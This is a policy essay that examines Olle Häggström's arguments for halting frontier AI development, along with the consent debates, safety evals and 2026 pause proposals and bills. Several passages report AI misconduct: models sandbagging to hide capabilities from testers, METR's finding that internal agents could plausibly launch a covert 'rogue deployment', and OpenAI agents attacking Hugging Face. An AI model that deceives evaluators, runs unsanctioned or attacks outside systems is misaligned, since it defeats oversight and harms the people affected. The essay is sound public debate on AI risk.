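Häggström rejects the idea that a company must get informed consent from the people whose lives it puts at risk, though this seems a natural extension of what doctors must do before they operate. The nearest case in the literature is geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, which would also affect almost everyone. Giving every person a veto would block any project that affects many people and stop the technological progress that has created so much wealth. Without a veto, some people would have to live with consequences they never accepted, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to speak of informed consent at all.

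Häggström asks instead for the population's collective, democratic consent. That would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who are well informed about it. "At present, we have none of this," he writes. He would want such consent even if there were no risk of extinction, because the companies' plans are likely to upend the labour market and transform every part of society.

Aaronson had already asked who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power, cars and the internet. This is a weak reply to the argument from extinction, since nobody who sold electric light thought it had a serious chance of killing everyone. But it does count against Häggström's broader demand. If it is unjust to transform society without a vote, then most of the technologies that shaped the modern world were introduced unjustly, yet few people would want to undo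 them.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker objects that people impose risks of death on one another every day, by driving to work or talking to someone while carrying the flu. He argues that anyone who opposes AI on the principle that it is wrong to endanger others is therefore a hypocrite. Häggström agrees that everyone may impose tiny risks, but he objects to the size of this one. Drivers also run the same risks that they impose, under traffic laws that voters can change. Decker is right, though, that the dispute then depends on which risk estimates to believe.

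Häggström does not say whose consent would be enough. In his essay for Opulens, he protests that all eight billion people risk annihilation because "a few thousand AI developers in Northern California" will not restrain themselves. An American election would give more people a say, but only in a country with about 4% of the world's population. Everyone else would still face a danger they had no say in, which is Hansson's objection.

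### What safety tests can show

The companies respond to the demand that they demonstrate safety by running evals, which are tests of a model's dangerous abilities, and publishing frameworks for how they will act on the results. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. Under it, OpenAI tests each model in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously, which includes doing AI research. It rates the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, and the model's overall rating is the worst of the four. The company's own rules then determine whether it may release the model. Anthropic and Google have similar frameworks.

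The approach makes sense because a model that can't do great harm is safe whatever its goals are, so a developer can release it without having solved alignment. A company that fixes its rules in advance may also find it harder to bend them when a profitable product is ready. Tests have sometimes changed what a company did. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview after the model found thousands of security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within weeks. Two months later Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safety guardrails. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for the cynics who see such safety warnings as marketing, but the sequence is also consistent with Anthropic waiting until it had built protections.

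Häggström acknowledges that no released model has yet caused a society-wide disaster. He attributes this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and thinks the tests will fail when it matters. One reason is that no finite number of tests can cover every situation that will arise once the public is using a model. He notes that people kept discovering previously unknown abilities in GPT-4 for many months after its release.

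This objection alone is not enough, since engineers cannot test an aircraft in every possible situation either. Häggström's more serious objection is that a sufficiently capable model, unlike an aircraft, may recognise a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The results are trustworthy only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive its testers, and that is part of what the tests are supposed to establish. He calls the procedure "largely circular" and therefore, strictly speaking, useless. In its April 2025 framework update, OpenAI listed sandbagging among the abilities that it was not yet testing for but hoped to develop tests for. Häggström takes this as close to an admission that the present approach does not work.

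"Useless" is too strong, because a test can still show that a model is capable of something dangerous, and a company can act on that, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The circularity affects tests in which a model does nothing alarming and the company concludes that it is safe. Häggström needs to be able to trust those results, since he wants proof of safety before release.

He also objects that companies have to run a model before they can test it. If it were dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers would be the first people it could manipulate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which studied the most capable internal models at four companies, concluded that AI agents working inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Nobody knows in advance which model will be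 the first truly dangerous one, so Häggström thinks developers should assume it is the next one.

### Why the companies carry on

Häggström rejects the charitable explanation that the companies' leaders do not know about the danger. In 2023, Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25%, and even 10% is five times Aaronson's limit.

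Häggström offers four explanations for the race that he thinks work together, though he admits that speculating about other people's psychology is fraught. Executives tell themselves that if they don't build the technology, someone else will. Each company believes that humanity will be better off if it gets to superintelligence first. Staff share a macho confidence that they will solve alignment in time. The market also rewards whoever moves fastest.

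The history of the companies supports the second explanation. DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI in turn distrusted OpenAI. The founders of each new company may have sincerely thought it safer than the last, but the result was a race between four developers where there had been only one.

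Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible" as an example of the belief that someone else will develop the technology anyway. He replies that explaining behaviour does not excuse it. He compares the companies to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The comparison partly supports the companies, because a player who cooperates alone loses and may not prevent the bad outcome, but it excuses them only if they have tried to change the game.

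Häggström's anger at fatalism has grown. In October 2026, after newly discovered flaws in the programming language PHP led to a surge of hacking, he blamed frontier models' skill at cyberattacks. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, was urging companies to repair their basic defences. When someone online accused him of having created the monster, Clinton answered that "it was always going to be this way". In *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, Häggström (2026) asked whether it had ever occurred to Clinton not to create the danger. He wrote that senior managers at Anthropic and OpenAI ought to be in prison and their companies closed down.

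Häggström does not name a law that anyone broke, and a short reply on social media is weak evidence of how a company reasons. But he has a point about the sequence of events. Altman warned in January that OpenAI's models were becoming dangerously good at hacking, and both companies then trained and released more capable ones. They may have been right to predict that a rival would soon have done the same, but their own choices helped make that prediction true.

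Some people who build these systems now make a similar charge. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Jacob Coxon left his job as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but conceded that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

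These statements make ignorance an even less plausible excuse, though they are also consistent with companies wanting to slow down but not daring to do so alone. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubts that explanation, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A state law would not bind every competitor, so a company could oppose one in good faith. Still, lobbying against audits is an odd thing for a company to do if it wants someone to restrain the whole industry.

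## What he wants stopped, by whom and until when

Häggström wants others to restrain the AI companies if they will not restrain themselves, and his demands have grown more urgent since he signed the 2023 letter. In his Lund lecture of May 2025, he wanted society to pull the emergency brake on the most powerful AI systems so that alignment research could catch up, but he did not say how long that might take. In the Opulens essay, he called for "strong interventions from legislators and other societal actors". In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, from May 2026, he argued for a moratorium that either stays in force indefinitely or ends only when there are proper guarantees that it is safe to proceed.

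By November, Häggström wanted the brakes applied to frontier AI development at once. In *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet*, Häggström (2026) shared the opening of a Norwegian newspaper's six-page profile of him, whose headline translates as "The AI companies are playing Russian roulette with humanity. We must brake". Four days later, after reading METR's report on Anthropic, he wrote that humanity was in very deep trouble unless it pulled the emergency brakes "pretty much immediately".

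The other event behind his urgency was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented incident" (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Häggström published four posts about it between 22 July and 19 August. In *What a crazy time to be alive* (September 2026), he concluded that OpenAI could not control its agents even at their current level of ability, and that its attitude to safety was very much insufficient. The incident supports both conclusions, but it is weaker evidence for a worldwide halt, since stricter security at one company might have prevented it.

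Häggström had already sided with Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite ban in spring 2023, so his call for a moratorium is a smaller change of mind than it looks. He now demands the longer halt himself and makes its end depend on a condition.

### What he leaves open

The 2023 letter called for a halt to work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, in a way that outsiders could verify. Häggström's later texts set no such threshold. He wants to stop "the race towards superintelligent AI", but that phrase describes a goal, and a regulator needs to know which training run or experiment to forbid.

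A limit on the computing power used in training might not address the danger that alarmed Häggström in November, though it would be the easiest rule to write. If AI speeds up research by finding better algorithms, a company could build a much more capable model without a bigger training run. Paul Christiano, whose interview Häggström recommended that month, made a narrower proposal that would address this. According to Häggström, Christiano wants the leading companies to pause certain kinds of algorithmic progress until they have substantially improved their security, because rival states could otherwise steal their discoveries and models. Such thefts would also make it harder to stop later, even if a company found that its systems were uncontrollable. Häggström reports the proposal approvingly but does not say whether his own moratorium would cover algorithms.

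He is equally vague about who would enforce the moratorium. It would come from humanity "or some relevant group of sufficiently powerful decision makers", which could mean the United Nations, the American and Chinese governments, or a few chief executives. He does not explain how any of them would check that the others had stopped.

Häggström argues that safety tests are largely circular. If he is right, tests alone can never provide the guarantees he requires for lifting the moratorium. Researchers would need another way to establish a model's goals, and until they found one, his two versions of the moratorium would be the same in practice.

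A citizen can reasonably ask for a law without drafting it. But a loosely written moratorium could fail to stop the dangerous work or could ban harmless research, so people who support the general idea could still disagree about nearly everything in it.

### Why solved alignment would not be enough

Häggström says that solving alignment would not be enough for the companies to carry on. He would still want people to think long and carefully before "(possibly) proceeding", in a way that respects democracy and everyone's right not to have their life uprooted without their consent.

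He worries that life might lose its meaning if AI could do everything for people. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to show that life could still be meaningful. Häggström calls the attempt heroic, but finds the book's worlds so weird that one could equally read it as proof of the opposite. He also worries that AI would concentrate power in a few hands, and that humans would gradually lose influence over society even without a machine rebellion.

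In the Lund lecture he used chess to illustrate this last process, known as gradual disempowerment. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov launched centaur chess, in which human players may consult a program. For a time a human with a machine played better than the machine alone. But by the late 2010s it was almost impossible to beat an opponent who always played the computer's move, and interest in centaur chess collapsed.

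Häggström sees signs of the same development in medicine. A study in Nature found that doctors using an AI system diagnosed less accurately than the system alone. The test covered only diagnosis through text, and he thought it far too early to say that AI had overtaken doctors. But if it does, doctors will be formally responsible for decisions they can only make worse by intervening. Across the economy, organisations under pressure to be efficient would remove people from decisions, and competitors that kept people involved on principle would go out of business, until humans no longer took part in running society.

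The story is a good reason not to treat alignment as the only problem, since each system in it could do exactly what its owner wanted. It is a less obvious reason for a moratorium on the most powerful systems, because organisations could hand over many decisions to existing models, and a ban on stronger ones would slow this but not stop it. Addressing Häggström's concern about dependence on AI therefore requires rules on how people use it, which his moratorium does not include.

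### Three routes to survival

Critics have accused Häggström of prophesying doom. He answers that there is a difference between saying that something will happen and saying that there is a risk of it, which anyone who buys fire insurance understands. He believes humanity could survive the AI race in three main ways:

1. Technical obstacles bring progress to a halt before AI can overpower humanity.
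2. Alignment turns out to be much easier than expected, or happens without any special effort.
3. Humanity stops the race and imposes an effective moratorium.

He takes all three possibilities seriously. Exponential growth tends to level off eventually, but he sees no strong reason to expect that soon. He gives easy alignment somewhat more credence than Yudkowsky and Soares do, mainly because the question is so difficult that everyone may be confused about it. He writes that the moratorium is "up to us".

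He bases his main argument against opponents of a moratorium on this. He argues that they must implicitly have so much confidence in AI progress stalling or alignment being easy that they see no need to act. He lacks that confidence and asks them to say how confident they are and why.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that progress stalls in time and, if it does not, a 50% chance that alignment proves easy. Suppose also that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would certainly be fatal. Without a moratorium, the risk of catastrophe is the chance that both escapes fail:

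0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Survival is the likelier outcome, but a 35% risk remains. To bring it down to 1%, an opponent would need to be far more confident, for example 90% sure of a stall and 90% sure that alignment would be easy without one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). A moratorium could also be worth attempting even if it would probably fail. On the same numbers, a one-in-five chance of success would cut the risk from 35% to 28%, provided a failed attempt did no harm.

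Häggström warns that the three routes overlap. A technical obstacle might only delay superintelligence until 2070, which could give researchers time to solve a moderately hard alignment problem. Or the combination of an obstacle and burdensome regulations might make the companies give up. Some futures also fall outside the three routes, such as one in which a pandemic destroys civilisation before AI can. The overlaps complicate the arithmetic, but they help his case because even an imperfect slowdown could improve the odds.

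The stall looks less likely now than when he wrote the post. In September he reported that Claude had solved the leading open problem in percolation theory, a branch of probability that studies how connected clusters form at random. Solving it had been his main professional dream from about 1993 until well into the 2000s. Such progress in mathematics is evidence against the idea that the technology was about to reach its limits, though it does not show that AI could take over a society.

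Some critics state their confidence openly, as Häggström asks. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious. Moa Johansson, who debated the subject with Häggström in 2023, is one of the six authors. But they also call "reckless hyperscaling", the companies' rush to build ever more computing capacity, a bigger threat, which gives them their own reason to want the race slowed. This complicates Häggström's picture of where the disagreement lies, because people who expect progress to stall need not oppose him.

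### Whether anyone can stop it

Häggström recognises one other group of opponents, who think that stopping the race is impossible. He calls this view "fatalistic and self-fulfilling crap". He was more polite in a podcast conversation with Adam Cwejman, political editor of the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten. Cwejman listed many political and market mechanisms that obstruct a stop, and concluded that "the die is cast; now we must wait for the outcome".

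Häggström accepted that the obstacles exist but objected to calling them insurmountable before anyone has tried to overcome them. He added that people can still choose not to create superintelligence, because it does not exist yet. This answers the claim that success is impossible, but Cwejman could still argue that it is very unlikely. People who believe that may reasonably prefer to work on something else, such as better defences.

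In August 2026, during the Swedish election campaign, Häggström raised the question of a pause in a special series on Swedish public radio and said he wanted the parties to take it seriously. Heath (2026) reports in *Då är loppet redan kört* that two weeks later the presenter asked representatives of all eight parliamentary parties to raise a hand if they thought a pause for the most powerful systems was a good idea. Only Anton Bylin of the Green Party did.

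Niels Paarup-Petersen of the Centre Party reasoned that the United States and China would continue regardless, so development would move to those who do not follow the rules. Erik Slottner, the minister responsible for digital policy, did not share the researchers' assessment of the danger. If they were right, he said, the race was already over, and it would be naive to think a single minister could influence the Chinese government. Heath also considers a pause unrealistic but rejects Slottner's conclusion, arguing that Sweden cannot eliminate pandemics or financial crises either, yet it builds up the capacity to detect them, limit the damage and recover. The comparison works for many harms from AI, but nobody can recover from extinction, the harm Häggström most wants to prevent.

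In the Lund lecture, Häggström named the race between the United States and China as an obstacle. He said the harsher international climate since Donald Trump's second inauguration had made it worse. He described the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 as a low point, where leaders competed to promise investment and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Häggström proposed mobilising the public, since various polls suggested that most people oppose the creation of superhuman AI. Public pressure might move a democratic government, but it is much less clear how it would move China's.

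In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models for some weeks. In a post on the future of Europe listed on his blog, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, Häggström wrote that the suspension ought to rouse people who, like himself, had neglected the geopolitics of AI. The episode showed that the government could restrain a leading company quickly when it wanted to, and that Europe had little say in the matter.

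Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives a more developed answer in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing. He also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, an American pause could be a first step towards an international agreement but could not replace one.

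### Whether a pause could do harm

Others think a halt is possible but fear its effects. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause if it were up to him, but he was less certain whether a partial pause would be good. A halt to large training runs alone, for instance, would leave companies free to accumulate chips and improve their algorithms. When the halt ended, they could make a sudden leap, and society would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

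Dario Amodei of Anthropic called "stopping or pausing AI development" "infeasible and undesirable" in the second of two essays on slowing AI, published on 30 November 2026. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits. In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that his father had died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. An economic objection, also from November 2026, is that a pause would end the investment boom in AI.

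Karnofsky's worry and the argument about investment are both tests of Häggström's claim about what opponents must believe, though neither was a reply to him. The economic objection fits his claim fairly well. Economies recover from a collapse in investment, so the economic cost of stopping could justify continuing only if the risk of extinction were small, and someone who thinks it small probably expects progress to stall or alignment to be easy. Amodei's view fits in part, since he believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

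Karnofsky's position does not fit any of Häggström's three escape routes. A person can doubt all three, want a worldwide moratorium and still oppose a particular campaign because it would probably produce only a partial one. Häggström could reply that he is asking for an effective moratorium. But people can only support a treaty, a law or a protest, and each may lead to something weaker that leaves them worse off. The three routes compare possible futures, but someone voting on a bill also needs to know which future it makes more likely.

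### What was on offer in 2026

By the end of 2026 several people inside the industry also wanted to slow down, though none of their main proposals went as far as Häggström's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Amodei used the same language in his September essay. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and said progress would "still seem fast".

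Häggström compared current AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei's proposal was to slow down to about 50. Häggström's reply was "You need to stop the car!" The analogy shows why a lower speed is no protection when nobody knows where the edge is. But it leaves out competing developers and the chance that a slower driver would see better, which is Amodei's reason for slowing down.

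In his second essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. In December, Häggström (2026) revised his comparison from 50 km/h to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

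Häggström's argument is the stronger one. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude would need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, because Anthropic could keep using its older models for research in the meantime. Lifland's group estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei does want the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Over six generations that would add up to between 12 and 18 months, and it would also bind Anthropic's American competitors.

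*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the other principles Amodei wants legislators to adopt. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Those measures could supply some of the verification missing from Häggström's moratorium, although Amodei intends them for an industry that keeps developing AI.

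The bills before the US Congress varied more. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to deal with models that have gone rogue. The act would help only if somebody noticed the rogue model in time and the switch still worked, whereas Häggström wants to prevent companies from building such models. The news site Transformer described three broader proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but much of what Häggström fears could happen inside a company before any release. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer to his demand because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start,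 which could be too late for someone who thinks the decisive events may be months away.

The closest match to what Häggström wants is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department to oversee the field. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the magazine Reason objected in a November headline that this would criminalise today's AI. Whether or not that objection is fair, the bill's sponsors had to specify which systems they would ban, and Häggström has not yet done so.
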